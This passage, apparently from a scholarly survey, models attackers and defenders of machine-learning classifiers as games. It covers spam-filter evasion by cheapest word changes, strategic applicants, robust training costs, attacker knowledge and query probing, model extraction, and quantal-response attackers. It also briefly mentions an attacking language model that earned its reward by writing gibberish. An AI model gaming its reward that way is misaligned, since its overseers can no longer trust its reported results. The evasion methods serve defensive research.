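$$\frac{p}{1-p}>\frac{L+1}{2}.$$

With $L=10$, the filter should block a message only if it is more than 85 per cent likely to be spam. The threshold rises to 98 per cent with $L=100$ and 99.8 per cent with $L=1000$.

The defence has its own costs. In *When Should You Defend Your Classifier?*, Samsinger, Merkle and colleagues (2021) point out that some defences classify each input many times with random variations, which can raise running costs by orders of magnitude. They add that every countermeasure proposed by then against subtly altered images made the classifier less accurate on ordinary images. The defender loses this accuracy even if nobody attacks.

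The attacker's payoff is the gain from success minus the cost of changing the input. That cost may be money or computing time, but often it is the value the input loses when it is changed. For example, a spammer could get past almost any filter by deleting the sales pitch, but the message would no longer sell anything.

### A spammer's cheapest disguise

Dalvi and colleagues' 2004 model puts these pieces together for a spam filter. A message $x$ is a list of features, such as whether each word in the vocabulary appears in it, and its true label $y$ is spam (+) or legitimate (−). The filter $f$ assigns a label. The spammer turns each spam message $x$ into $a(x)$, which may be the same message, and cannot touch legitimate mail. The payoffs are

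$$u_D=\sum_{x,y}P(x,y)\Big[g_D\big(f(a(x)),y\big)-\sum_{i\in M}V_i\Big],$$

$$u_A=\sum_{x,y}P(x,y)\Big[g_A\big(f(a(x)),y\big)-W\big(x,a(x)\big)\Big].$$

Here $g_D$ and $g_A$ give the value of each outcome to the two players, $V_i$ is the cost of measuring feature $i$, and $M$ is the set of features the filter uses. $W$ adds up the costs of the features the spammer changes. Measuring features costs almost nothing in spam filtering, so the experiments did not test the measurement term. In counter-terrorism, Dalvi and colleagues note, measurement can require many staff and expensive equipment.

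A full equilibrium is infeasible to compute even for small versions of this game. Ten yes-or-no features allow 1,024 messages, and the number of ways to label them has more than 300 digits. Dalvi and colleagues therefore work through only three moves.

The defender begins with a naive Bayes filter built on the assumption that nobody is trying to fool it. The filter gives each feature a score, the logarithm of how many times more common the feature is in spam than in legitimate mail. It adds up the scores and blocks the message if the total exceeds a threshold derived from the payoffs as above.

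The spammer, who knows the scores, then looks for the lowest-cost set of changes that brings the total below the threshold. In a made-up example, a message is 4 points over. Replacing the word "free" removes 2.5 points and costs 3, because the substitute sells less well. Adding "meeting" or "agenda" removes 1.5 points each, and adding "syntax" removes 1.2, at a cost of 1 per word. Adding all three words costs least, removing 4.2 points for a cost of 3. A spammer who gains 20 from a delivered message will do this, while one who gains 2 will leave the message unchanged and let the filter block it. With thousands of features, this is a version of the knapsack problem, which is NP-hard, but rounding the scores allows a fast solution to any desired precision.

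Finally, the defender recalculates how likely each message is to be spam, given what the spammer will do. Only one quantity changes, the probability that a spam message looks like $x'$ when it arrives:

$$P_a(x'\mid +)=\sum_{x:\,a(x)=x'}P(x\mid +).$$

The sum runs over every spam message that the spammer would send in the form $x'$. Suppose that before the attack one spam message looked like $x'$ for every three legitimate ones, so the filter delivered them all. If the spammer now disguises 30 other spam messages as $x'$, the odds of spam rise to 31 to 3, or about 10.3 to 1. At $L=10$ the threshold for blocking is 5.5 to 1, so the filter starts blocking these messages. At $L=100$ the threshold is 50.5 to 1, so the filter still delivers them.

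Dalvi and colleagues tested this on 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages. The spammer gained 20 for each spam message delivered. In one scenario the spammer could add words, and in another it could replace words with synonyms, losing 1 for each word added or replaced.

| Filter and attack | Missed spam, $L=10$ | Missed spam, $L=1000$ |
|---|---|---|
| Original filter, no attack | 94 | 165 |
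| Original filter, added words | 481 | 481 |
| Adjusted filter, added words | 93 | 164 |
| Original filter, synonyms | 408 | 414 |
| Adjusted filter, synonyms | 164 | 229 |

The spammer got every message past the original filter by adding words, and the adjusted filter completely undid the damage. It also blocked fewer legitimate messages than the original filter had without an attack, and in most cases it blocked none. A spammer would rarely send obvious spam unaltered, so a message that looks like obvious spam is more likely to be legitimate.

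These results test the adjusted filter against the attack it was built for, by a spammer who was still aiming at the original filter and whose costs the defender knew. Lowd and Meek, in *Adversarial Learning*, also object that the model gives the attacker perfect knowledge of the filter. When Dalvi and colleagues ran the word-adding contest over repeated rounds, with the spammer repeatedly training a copy of the current filter, it never settled. Words that had looked innocent became suspicious once spammers used them, so the spammers dropped them, and two rounds later the words looked innocent again. The defender's payoff went back and forth between two values, but the adjusted filter did better than an ordinary one in every round.

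### A bound or a price

Dalvi's model assigns the spammer a cost for each change. Most work on image classifiers instead limits the size of the change and assigns no cost within that limit. Vorobeychik treats these as variants of one problem, and they allow the same disguises when success is all or nothing. For example, if a spammer gains 20 from success and each changed word costs 1, the spammer can change about 20 words before the cost exceeds the gain, so a limit of 20 words would permit the same messages.

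Within those limits, the attacker behaves differently in the two versions. With a price, the spammer picks the cheapest disguise that works, so the adjusted filter can predict where disguised messages will end up. With a bound, an attacker has no reason to stop early and may use the full allowance to make the error as large as possible. A price also makes the attack depend on the stakes. If a delivered message becomes worth 40, the spammer will change up to 40 words, while a modeller who uses a bound has to notice the change and reset the bound. Only a price gives the attacker a reason not to attack when a disguise would cost more than it earned.

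The form of the cost also matters, because a defender who assumes the wrong one will prepare for the wrong kind of attack. Lowd and Meek use a linear cost, $\sum_i a_i|x_i-x_i^{0}|$, where $x^{0}$ is the message the attacker would ideally send and $a_i$ is the cost of changing feature $i$ by one unit. Against a filter that adds up weighted features, an attacker who can change them freely then puts all the effort into the feature with the most effect per unit of cost. Brückner and Scheffer instead use half the squared distance. Small changes then cost almost nothing, doubling a change quadruples its cost, and the best attack changes all the features in proportion to their weights.

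A bound makes sense when the attacker faces a real limit, as when an image must look unchanged to a human or a malware author can't remove the code that does the damage. A price fits better when each change reduces the attacker's profit. Neither is easy to measure. Vorobeychik notes that the usual distance measures don't capture whether malware still works after the change, and that altering a few words can change what a text means. Leaving out the attacker's costs can produce a degenerate equilibrium, as in one of the image-classifier games discussed later.

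### Applicants who bear no ill will

The same mathematics covers people who only want a favourable decision. Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, start from the finding that children do better at school when their parents own more books. If a school used this in admissions, parents would soon buy books that nobody reads. Here the school is the defender and the applicant is the attacker, though the applicant breaks no rules and may be the kind of student the school wants.

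The school publishes a rule $f$ that returns 1 for acceptance and −1 for rejection. The applicant then changes the application from $x$ to $a(x)$ at a cost $c(x,a(x))$. If $h(x)$ is the correct decision on the original application, the payoffs are

$$u_D=\Pr\big[h(x)=f(a(x))\big],\qquad u_A=\mathbb{E}\big[f(a(x))-c(x,a(x))\big].$$

Going from −1 to 1 is a gain of 2, so a rejected applicant makes a change only if it costs less than 2. Suppose each book costs 0.02 on this scale, so a household will buy up to 99 of them. The school wants to admit children from homes with more than 100 books. If it publishes that cutoff, every household with at least two books will buy enough to get its child admitted. If it asks for 200 books instead, only households that already have more than 100 will buy the rest, and the school admits exactly the children it wants.

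This works because the cost of changing an application from $x$ to $y$ is what Hardt and colleagues call separable: $c(x,y)=\max\{0,\,c_2(y)-c_1(x)\}$, a score for the new application minus a score for the old one, or zero if the difference is negative. The best rule is then always a cutoff, so the school only has to find where to set it. *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (2020) calls the assumption unrealistic, because it implies that for any two applications, the change has zero cost in at least one direction. Hardt and colleagues prove that for general costs, even getting close to the best rule is NP-hard. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) also considers rules that are only locally optimal.

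The higher cutoff burdens families, because a household with 101 books now has to buy 99 more for a place that its child deserved anyway. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (2018) finds more generally that the institution's best commitment imposes a high cost on individuals, and that for a broad class of cost functions any Nash equilibrium that differs from it imposes less. The school's payoff leaves this cost out, so a school that cares about it has to add it to the payoff.

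### Zero-sum or general-sum

Zero-sum payoffs would clearly be wrong in a model of admissions, because both sides gain when a good student gets in. It is less obvious whether they would be wrong in a model of spammers or other attackers.

The best argument for zero-sum payoffs is that the defender needs no information about what the attacker wants. Whatever change an attacker makes, and for whatever reason, it can't cause more error than the most harmful change within the same bound. Ehrenberg, Ganz and Rosenfeld (2024), in *Adversaries With Incentives*, express this as an equation. Let $u$ be the attacker's payoff from each possible wrong label, $\Lambda$ the set of all such payoffs between 0 and 1, and $\delta_u$ the change that an attacker with payoff $u$ would make. Training against the most harmful attacker then amounts to solving

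$$\min_f\max_{u\in\Lambda}\mathbb{E}\big[\ell\big(y,f(x+\delta_u)\big)\big],$$

which protects against every possible aim at once. The guarantee covers only attackers who stay within the bound, however.

Such broad protection reduces accuracy. Ehrenberg and colleagues trained classifiers on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs of animals and vehicles. They trained some against an attacker who wants any error, and others against one who gains only when an animal is mistaken for a vehicle or a vehicle for an animal. The table gives the percentage of images that each classifier got right.

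| Attacker assumed in training | No attack | Attacker who wants the other category | Attacker who wants any error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Wants the other category | 85.1 | 73.4 | 33.4 |
| Wants any error | 79.8 | 67.4 | 45.5 |

When the defender is right about the attacker's aim, it gains 6 points under attack and 5 points on ordinary images. If the attacker will accept any error, the same classifier does 12 points worse than the cautious one. The defender gains less from knowing the aim when the attacker wants confusions within a category, such as a dog that passes for a cat. Training for that aim gains only 3 points under attack and loses about 1 on ordinary images, because those confusions are the easiest to cause and the cautious classifier already protects against them.

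*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification* (2016) agrees with Brückner and Scheffer that zero-sum payoffs are too pessimistic, and argues that they lead to suboptimal defences. Vorobeychik replies that training on attacked examples doesn't depend on zero-sum payoffs. The defender can generate the examples from any model of the attacker, including one that imitates recorded human behaviour, and the method has also worked in general-sum settings.

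General-sum models also have a weakness, since their advice is only as good as the payoffs they assume. In a zero-sum game, an attacker who departs from the equilibrium can only help a defender who sticks to it, but Brückner and Scheffer warn that in a general-sum game such a departure can leave both players arbitrarily badly off. The stated reward may also fail to capture what attackers want. For example, one attacking language model, discussed later, earned its reward by writing gibberish.

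Mistakes about the attacker's costs can be just as damaging. Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld (2023), in *One-Shot Strategic Classification Under Unknown Costs*, prove that for any two different cost functions of a common type, there are data on which a classifier that is perfect under one does no better than a coin toss under the other. Being cautious doesn't solve the problem. If books in the admissions example really cost 0.04 each, households will buy at most 49, and the school that cautiously asked for 200 will turn away every deserving child from a home with 101 to 150 books.

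That theorem concerns the worst possible data, and Hardt and colleagues got better results on real data. They used 7,076 short reviews from the Brazilian social network Apontador, half of them spam, and guessed the spammers' costs very roughly, using only three different values for 15 features. They tested their classifier against simulated spammers whose true costs differed from the guess. It still did better than a standard classifier that ignored gaming, even when the spammers changed their reviews only a little. A rough guess of the costs can therefore be better than none, though it isn't guaranteed to be.

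As a middle course, a defender can prepare for a limited set of possible attackers. Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld list the costs they consider plausible and minimise the worst error over that list, and Ehrenberg and colleagues do the same with aims, as in the animal-and-vehicle experiment. This seems the most sensible default when the defender knows only a little about the attacker. The list has to include the attacker's true cost or aim, but each addition brings the defender closer to sacrificing as much as it would under the zero-sum approach.

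### When a defence pays

None of this settles whether to defend at all. Samsinger and colleagues study that question in a simultaneous game where the defender chooses between an ordinary classifier and a robust one, and the attacker chooses whether to attack. An attempt costs the attacker $k$, success brings $G$, and failure brings a penalty $F$. If $s$ is the attack success rate, an attempt earns $sG-(1-s)F-k$ on average, so attacking pays when

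$$s>\mu=\frac{k+F}{G+F}.$$

The ordinary classifier gets a share $a_1$ of unaltered inputs right and a share $r_1$ of attacked ones. For the robust classifier the shares are $a_2$ and $r_2$, with $a_1>a_2>r_2>r_1$. If both cost the same to run and every error is equally bad, the robust one is the better choice when the share of inputs under attack exceeds

$$\rho^*=\frac{a_1-a_2}{(a_1-a_2)+(r_2-r_1)}.$$

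The attacker's behaviour depends on where $\mu$ lies. The last column of the table uses made-up figures, with $k=1$, $G=100$, $r_1=5$ per cent and $r_2=50$ per cent.

| Condition | What the attacker does | Penalty $F$ in the example |
|---|---|---|
| $\mu<1-r_2$ | Always attacks | below 98 |
| $1-r_2<\mu<1-r_1$ | Depends on the defender | 98 to 1,880 |
| $\mu>1-r_1$ | Never attacks | above 1,880 |

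In the middle case, both sides randomize if the attacker controls a larger share of the inputs than $\rho^*$. With a penalty of 500 and accuracies of 95 and 87 per cent on unaltered inputs, the defender uses the ordinary classifier 74 per cent of the time and the attacker alters 15 per cent of all inputs. As in the inspection game, the other side's payoffs determine each side's probability. If the attacker controls a smaller share than $\rho^*$, the defender always uses the ordinary classifier and the attacker alters every input it controls.

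Samsinger and colleagues doubt that mixed outcomes matter much in practice, because a small change in one side's behaviour makes the other switch to a pure strategy. They expect most real attackers to be in the top row, since attempts take little effort and failures usually go unpunished. The defender's decision then depends on what share of inputs the attacker controls. In one well-known set of results on CIFAR-10, robust training lowered accuracy on ordinary images from 95.2 to 87.3 per cent, and they calculate that it is worthwhile only if more than about 17 per cent of inputs are under attack. For a second set of results, the threshold is about 10 per cent. They think the real share could be as low as 1 per cent, in which case a rational defender would leave the classifier undefended even though the attacker always attacks.

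That conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that all errors cost the same, which Samsinger and colleagues acknowledge is a simplification. If an error on an attacked input costs $m$ times as much as an error on an ordinary one, the term $r_2-r_1$ in the formula is multiplied by $m$. The 17 per cent threshold then falls to about 2 per cent at $m=10$ and about 1 per cent at $m=20$. Ignoring the attacker is probably reasonable for a company that sorts holiday photos, but not for a bank that checks faces before it releases money.

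## Stating what each player knows and how well it reasons

A modeller can predict little from even a correct table of payoffs without specifying what each player knows. An attacker may know the defender's move, the inner workings of its system, or its payoffs. For a fraudster targeting a bank, these are today's limit on card charges (the move), how the bank's software decides what to block (the inner workings), and what the bank loses from a fraud and from an annoyed customer (the payoffs).

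An attacker can have one kind of knowledge without the others. Suppose a program draws a new limit at random every morning, and an employee leaks its code. The fraudster then knows the inner workings but not that day's limit or the bank's losses. Whether a player knows the other's move determines the order of play. The other two kinds of knowledge matter whatever the order is, as does how well each player reasons from what it knows.

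### Access to the system

An attacker may have full access to the model's code and parameters, query access only, or no access, which means preparing the attack blind. In a game, these are three states of belief. Let $v$ stand for the facts about the system that the defender knows and the attacker may not, and let $p_A(v)$ be the attacker's probability for each possibility. The attacker then chooses

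$$\arg\max_{a\in A}\sum_v p_A(v)\,u_A(a,v).$$

An attacker with full access assigns probability 1 to the true $v$, and one with no access keeps its initial guess. An attacker with query access updates its guess after each answer by Bayes' rule, $p_A(v\mid\text{answer})\propto p_A(v)\Pr(\text{answer}\mid v)$.

The bank's system has a single parameter, the limit, so here the parameter and the move are the same. Suppose the fraudster thinks limits of 500, 200 and 50 dollars are equally likely. With no access, the best charge is 499 dollars, which goes through one time in three and brings in about 166 dollars on average. If the fraudster first tries 499 on a spare card, the average for the next card rises to about 233 dollars. With full access, the average is 249 dollars. A single query therefore provides most of the benefit of full access, and two queries always reveal the limit. Systems with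 more parameters take more queries, but "black-box" is a poor label for an attacker who can send unlimited queries.

*Adversarial Machine Learning: Perspectives from Adversarial Risk Analysis* (Ríos Insua, Naveiro and colleagues, 2020) matches white-box attacks to sequential games, black-box attacks to simultaneous games, and gray-box attacks to sequential games in which the defender has private information. But its black-box attacker can send queries, and an attacker who has learned from the answers knows something about the defender's choice before attacking. A simultaneous game fits an attacker with no access much better.

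They also think that attackers almost never have full access, except perhaps insiders. This claim is too strong for models whose developers publish the parameters, but it is a fair warning about many experiments. In *Protecting Classifiers From Attacks* (2020), Gallego, Naveiro and colleagues describe a network that classifies 99 per cent of handwritten digits correctly, but only 62 per cent after a standard attack that uses the network's own parameters. The lower figure is weak evidence of how the network would perform against an attacker who doesn't have those parameters.

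An attacker who knows the defender's payoffs can sometimes do without access to the system. A fraudster who knew the bank's costs, and knew that the bank expected its limit to leak, could work out without any test charges that the limit is 200.

### Common knowledge

To make that deduction, the fraudster must know the bank's costs and also what the bank believes about fraudsters, including what it thinks they know. Game theorists usually simplify this by assuming common knowledge. A fact is common knowledge if both players know it, each knows that the other knows it, each knows that the other knows that, and so on without end. The standard solutions treat the whole table of payoffs as common knowledge.

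Ríos Insua and colleagues object that attackers try to hide this information. The objection is weaker when the attacker sees the defence before choosing, because then only the defender needs to know the other side's payoffs.

How much harm this does depends on the game. In the inspection game, a user who gains $G$ from a successful attack and loses 5 when caught will attack if $G(1-p)>5p$, where $p$ is the inspection rate. A provider that can commit to a visible rate needs to know only the user's gain. But the right rate is 1/2 if the gain is 5 and 3/4 if it is 15, so a provider that misjudges the gain will choose the wrong rate.

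### Types of attacker

In 1967 John Harsanyi proposed a way to put such ignorance inside the game. Each player has a type, which determines its payoffs and which only that player knows. The other player has probabilities over the types. In a Bayesian game where only the attacker's type $\tau$ is uncertain, with probabilities $\pi(\tau)$, a Bayes-Nash equilibrium is a defender strategy $\sigma_D$ and an attacker strategy $a(\tau)$ for each type such that

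$$\sigma_D\in\arg\max_{\sigma}\sum_\tau \pi(\tau)\,u_D(\sigma,a(\tau)),\qquad a(\tau)\in\arg\max_{a\in A}u_A(\sigma_D,a;\tau)\ \text{ for every }\tau.$$

Suppose a share $h$ of the users in the inspection game gain 15 from a successful attack, and the rest gain 5 as before. The provider commits to a visible inspection rate, and users who are indifferent refrain from attacking. At a rate of 1/2, only the high-gain users attack. Inspections cost an average of 1 per request, and half of the attacks get through at a cost of 10 each, so the provider's total cost is $1+5h$ per request. At a rate of 3/4, nobody attacks and the cost is 1.5. A rate between these two is never best. If $h$ is below 20 per cent, raising the rate above 1/2 costs more than it saves until the rate reaches 3/4 and the remaining attacks stop. If $h$ is above 20 per cent, each increase saves more than it costs, so the provider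 should raise the rate to 3/4.

So inspecting at 1/2 is better when $h$ is below 10 per cent, and inspecting at 3/4 is better when it is above. Inspecting too rarely can lose more than inspecting too often. A provider that inspects at 3/4 when there are no high-gain users loses an extra 0.5 per request. A provider that inspects at 1/2 when 30 per cent of users are high-gain loses 2.5 instead of 1.5, and the gap keeps growing with $h$. A provider that is unsure about $h$ can use its average, since both losses are linear in $h$. If it thinks 0 and 30 per cent are equally likely, the average is 15 per cent and it should choose 3/4.

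When neither side sees the other's choice, the inspection rate changes when high-gain users reach 20 per cent of all users, because the provider mixes only if one request in five is an attack. Below 20 per cent, all the high-gain users attack, enough of the others join in to make up the fifth, and the provider inspects half of requests. Above 20 per cent, the high-gain users can supply all the attacks alone, and the provider has to inspect three quarters of requests to keep them indifferent between attacking and not attacking. The order of play therefore changes the best inspection rate when $h$ is between 10 and 20 per cent, whereas it did not when all users were alike.

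The weak point is $\pi$, because Harsanyi's solution assumes that both players share the same probabilities over types and that these are common knowledge. In the simultaneous game, each user needs to know $h$ to attack at the equilibrium rate. Ríos Insua and colleagues consider this assumption hardly more realistic than assuming that the payoffs are known.

### Forecasting the attacker without an equilibrium

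Adversarial risk analysis, which dates from 2009, drops the requirement that the two sides' beliefs be consistent with each other. The analyst advises only one side and treats the other side's choice as an uncertain event to forecast. Ríos Insua and colleagues set out the steps for applying this method to machine learning.

The defender begins by writing down the attacker's decision problem, including the possible attacks, what the attacker knows when choosing, and what each outcome is worth to it. Wherever the defender doesn't know a number, it puts a probability distribution. It then draws one value from each distribution, works out the best attack for an attacker with those values, and repeats this many times. The share of draws in which an attack comes out best is the defender's forecast for that attack. Finally, the defender picks the defence with the highest average payoff against the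 forecast. With a capital $U_A$ for the attacker's uncertain payoff, this is

$$p_D(a\mid d)=\Pr\Big[a=\arg\max_{x\in A}U_A(d,x)\Big],\qquad d^*\in\arg\max_{d\in D}\sum_{a\in A}p_D(a\mid d)\,u_D(d,a).$$

In the inspection game, suppose the provider thinks a user's gain from attacking is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10. If it inspects half of requests, users with a gain above 5 attack, which is half of them, and the provider's cost is 3.5. At an inspection rate of 60 per cent, a quarter of users attack and the cost is 2.2. At two thirds, nobody attacks and the cost is about 1.33, the lowest the provider can achieve. A provider that used only the average gain of 5 in the original game would inspect half of requests, expecting no attacks and a cost of about 1, but its actual cost would be 3.5.

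A Bayesian game with the same distribution would recommend the same rate, because the users see the rate and have nothing to guess about the provider. The methods diverge when the attacker has to guess about the defence. To forecast the attacker's choice, the defender then needs the attacker's beliefs about the defence, which depend on what the attacker thinks the defender believes about attacks, and so on. Ríos Insua and colleagues stop at the level where the defender has no more information and use a deliberately vague distribution there. This is practical but somewhat arbitrary, since the answer may depend on where the defender stops. The method relaxes the assumptions about what the players know but not about how well they reason, since it still assumes that the attacker picks the best attack given its beliefs.

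Naveiro, Redondo and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial classification: An adversarial risk analysis approach*, applied the method to spam. They start from Dalvi's 2004 sum over the possible originals of a received message $x'$, which counts each one fully or not at all because the filter knows exactly what the spammer will do. Naveiro and colleagues weight each original by the forecast probability of the change:

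$$P_a(x'\mid +)=\sum_x p_D(x\to x')\,P(x\mid +).$$

In the earlier example, 30 disguised spam messages raised the odds that $x'$ was spam to 31 to 3, above the threshold of 5.5 to 1 for blocking. If the defender thinks each disguise only 40 per cent likely, the 30 messages count as 12. The odds are then 13 to 3, or about 4.3 to 1, and the filter delivers the message.

They tested this on 4,601 emails, 1,813 of them spam, recording only which of 54 words each email contained. The simulated spammer could add one word. It gained 5 for a delivered message, lost 5 for a blocked one and lost 0.5 for adding the word. Naveiro Flores's doctoral thesis, *Contribuciones a la Seguridad del Aprendizaje Automático* (2020), includes this work. It gives the averages over 100 random splits of the data and adds tests on other collections with two added words. Gallego and colleagues extended the method to malware.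 Their classifier used 76 yes-or-no features to sort programs into trojans, adware, viruses and harmless software, and the attacker could change one feature. The table shows the percentage of items each classifier got right.

| Test | Ordinary classifier, no attack | Ordinary classifier, attacked | With a forecast of the attacker, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spambase emails, one added word | 88.6 | 76.1 | 91.9 |
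| Spambase emails, two added words | – | 72.4 | 90.4 |
| Enron emails, two added words | – | 53.4 | 82.4 |
| Ling-Spam emails, two added words | – | 80.0 | 95.8 |
| Malware, one changed feature | 68 | 52 | 66 |

In the first test, the attack raised the share of spam that the ordinary filter missed from 19 to 50 per cent. The new filter missed 18 per cent of spam and blocked about 2 per cent of legitimate mail, while the ordinary filter blocked roughly 7 per cent. On the Enron and Ling-Spam collections, the ordinary filter missed every spam message when attacked.

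In the malware test, Gallego and colleagues also tried a defence that allowed for tampering but had no model of the attacker. It treated every program one change away from the observed one as an equally likely original, and it got 52 per cent right, no better than the ordinary classifier. To use the forecast, they drew programs from clean data, simulated what the attacker would do to each malicious one, and kept the originals whose altered versions were close to the observed program. Modelling what the attacker wanted raised accuracy to 66 per cent.

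These results are good, but they are for a defender who is unsure about the attacker and right on average, because both experiments centred the defender's distributions on the attacker's true values. Naveiro and colleagues did vary one of those values, the attacker's estimate of how likely the filter was to block a message. When the attacker's estimates were close to the assumed ones, the forecast did about as well as a game-theoretic solution that took them as known, and did worse if it allowed for too much uncertainty. When the estimates were further off, the forecast did better than that solution, and its accuracy stayed above 87 per cent in every case. But the attacker's estimates were still scattered around the assumed value. A defender who is wrong about what spammers want might do much worse.

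The method can also be slow, because a message with $n$ words has $2^n$ possible alterations and the filter has to simulate the spammer's decision for every possible original. Sampling half of the originals lowered accuracy only from 91.9 to 90.5 per cent in the one-word test, and Naveiro Flores used this sampling for the two-word tests.

When the players are language models, nobody has a table of payoffs to put distributions on. *LLM-Stackelberg Games* (Zhu, 2025) instead gives the leader a conjecture about the follower, a model that maps each message to a distribution of responses. In equilibrium, the leader's prompt is optimal given the conjecture, and the conjecture is the one in the allowed class closest to the follower's actual behaviour. In Zhu's application, the leader is the attacker, who writes fraudulent emails aimed at a particular person. A conjecture fitted to behaviour can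 match every response seen so far and still be wrong about how the follower would respond to messages that nobody has sent.

### Attackers who make mistakes

The provider in the inspection game relies on users noticing that, at a rate of 51 per cent, an attack loses them 0.1 on average. Real people may not notice, or may not care. Quantal response, which Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey brought into game theory in 1995, assumes only that people choose better actions more often. In its usual form,

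$$\sigma_A(a\mid d)=\frac{e^{\lambda u_A(d,a)}}{\sum_{x\in A}e^{\lambda u_A(d,x)}}.$$

At $\lambda=0$ the attacker picks at random, and as $\lambda$ grows the choice approaches a best response. The value of $\lambda$ depends on the units of the payoffs. If a modeller switches from dollars to cents, $\lambda$ has to fall by a factor of 100 to describe the same behaviour.

With $\lambda=1$ in the inspection game, about 48 per cent of users attack at an inspection rate of 51 per cent, and the provider's cost is about 3.35 instead of the 1.02 it expected. Its best rate is now about 77 per cent, where 6 per cent of users still attack and the cost is about 1.68. With $\lambda=5$, the best rate falls to about 59 per cent and the cost to about 1.23. These results weaken the usual defence of assuming that ties break in the provider's favour, because slightly adjusting the rate barely affects users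 who respond only roughly to payoffs.

The evidence from people comes mostly from physical security games, in which subjects choose a target after seeing how well each one is guarded. Rahman, Sayed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Best Response*, report that experiments published in 2013 supported quantal response, and that such studies typically find $\lambda$ between 0.5 and 2. A system for protecting US ports also used the model. A rival method called MATCH limits the damage from any deviation from best response without predicting the deviation, and it can do better than quantal response when the defender has $\lambda$ wrong. This evidence doesn't show how people choose inputs to a classifier or a chatbot, and the estimates of $\lambda$ can't simply be carried over because they depend on the units of the payoffs.

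In an August 2026 study, Rahman and colleagues tested strategies for a defender who commits to one after misjudging the attacker. The defender hides a decoy on one of 16 machines in a network, and the attacker knows the probability of the decoy being on each machine but not where it is. One strategy assumes a perfectly rational attacker who breaks ties in the defender's favour. Six others assume quantal response, each with a different value of $\lambda$. They ran all seven against simulated attackers with the same six values, in four versions of the game. The quantal strategies did better than the first strategy in all 144 comparisons, including those where the assumed $\lambda$ was far from the true one.

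The reason is that the strategy for a perfect attacker left five machines exactly equally attractive to the attacker, though not equally harmful to the defender. The predicted payoff was −76.92, but the result was about −77.4 because the simulated attackers spread themselves over all five. With an older scoring system for the machines' vulnerabilities, the predicted payoff was −63.1 and the result was about −80.

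In the main game, however, the quantal strategies gained only 0.03 to 0.49 points. The gains of 46 to 175 per cent reported in the abstract are hard to reconcile with average payoffs of −77.25 and −77.44 for the two approaches. The advantage also depends on attackers who make mistakes or break ties against the defender. Against 18 simulated attackers with various decision rules, one fixed quantal strategy won 12 times, roughly tied twice and narrowly lost four times, to attackers that usually or always picked the best target. The losses were at most 0.24 points, so the strategy still seems a sensible precaution.

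A less rational attacker can be more dangerous. In the eight-machine version, the defender's best payoff was −48.94 against a perfectly rational attacker, −51.19 against one with $\lambda=0.5$, and −47.34 against a nearly random one with $\lambda=0.1$.

### How wrong assumptions show in data

The first sign of a wrong assumption is a gap between the payoff the model predicted and the payoff the defender gets, but the gap doesn't show which assumption is wrong. A provider that can vary its inspection rate learns more. The table shows the percentage of users who attack at each visible inspection rate under four assumptions.

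| Assumption about users | 51% | 60% | 70% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All gain 5, best response | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One in ten gains 15, the rest 5, best response | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Gains spread evenly from 0 to 10, best response | 48 | 25 | 0 | 0 |
| All gain 5, quantal response with $\lambda=1$ | 48 | 27 | 12 | 5 |

A small group with high gains produces an attack rate that stays flat and then drops suddenly. If users don't know the rate, a change in it won't affect the attack rate, at least until they find out. An attacker with query access may leave a trail of test inputs, such as card charges that get closer and closer to the limit.

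Varied gains and careless reasoning are harder to separate. The last two rows are almost the same at 51 and 60 per cent, and a slightly different spread of gains would match the rest of the quantal row too. The provider therefore can't tell from total counts whether it has misjudged what users want or how well they reason, but it can tell from records of individual users. A user with a fixed gain who responds optimally always makes the same choice at a given rate, while a user who makes mistakes sometimes attacks and sometimes doesn't.

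A defence that deters everyone produces no such data. At an inspection rate of 80 per cent, the first three rows all show zero attacks, so a provider that started there could learn whether 51 per cent would have been enough only by lowering the rate for some requests and accepting the attacks that followed.

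## Deciding who moves first

As with the bank's secret card limit, acting earlier doesn't by itself make a player the first mover. *SoK* (Chandrasekaran, Jia and colleagues, 2021), a survey of machine learning governance, gives an example without an attacker. Two contractors compete to build a model for the same client, and neither sees the other's design. One of them will finish earlier, but the survey treats their choices as simultaneous because "no one goes first".

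To determine the order of moves, a modeller needs to know what each player had seen of the other's choice when it made its own, and whether it could still change that choice afterwards. A player whose choice is visible isn't the leader if it can still revise that choice. For example, spammers can study a filter for days, but if the provider replaces it before they have sent much mail, most of their mail will face a filter they haven't studied.

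Who moves first can also differ between parts of one defence. In *Computing Equilibria with Partial Commitment*, Conitzer (2016) explains that researchers usually make the defender the leader in security games because attackers can watch the guards repeatedly and learn how often they protect each place. If attackers can't watch, a Nash equilibrium is arguably the more natural solution. Conitzer studies the cases in between, where the attacker sees some aspects of the defence but not others. For example, a company might publish the weights of its content filter but keep secret how it picks accounts for manual review. The company then moves first in choosing the filter, but its choice of accounts is treated as simultaneous with the attacker's move.

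### Four questions about a deployed system

If the weights are public, attackers can try as many attacks as they like on a private copy, and the developer can't recall the copies. The developer is then the leader and has only one move.

*Can the attacker send test queries?* Keeping the weights secret doesn't by itself make the game simultaneous. Chandrasekaran and colleagues describe model extraction, in which an attacker sends a model many queries and uses the answers to build a copy that behaves similarly. One reason to build the copy is to use it to plan further attacks. Some of the same researchers have argued that extraction is inevitable for any reasonably accurate model, because its useful answers also reveal information about the model.

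*Can the defender see an attack before responding?* The answer is yes only if the defender sees the attack before the harm is done. An email provider can learn from complaints about the first thousand messages of a campaign and block the other million. But a chatbot's owner can't take back dangerous instructions the chatbot has already given out, however fast the owner retrains it.

*How quickly can each side change?* This matters most when both sides can see each other and both can adjust, as with spam.

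| System | Does the attacker see the defence? | Does the defender see the attack in time? | Order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model with published weights | Yes | No | Defender leads |
| Hosted model, unlimited queries, monthly updates | Mostly, through queries | Rarely | Defender leads |
| Spam filter retrained every few hours, weekly campaigns | Yes, but it soon changes | Yes | Attacker leads |
| Secret scoring rule, one application per person | No | No | Simultaneous |

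### The dispute over who leads

Researchers who study spam filters disagree about who moves first. One of Brückner and Scheffer's conditions for safely playing a Nash strategy is that the spammer has no information about the filter before generating the mail. A spammer who can probe the filter violates that condition, so they turned to a sequential model in which the defender moves first.

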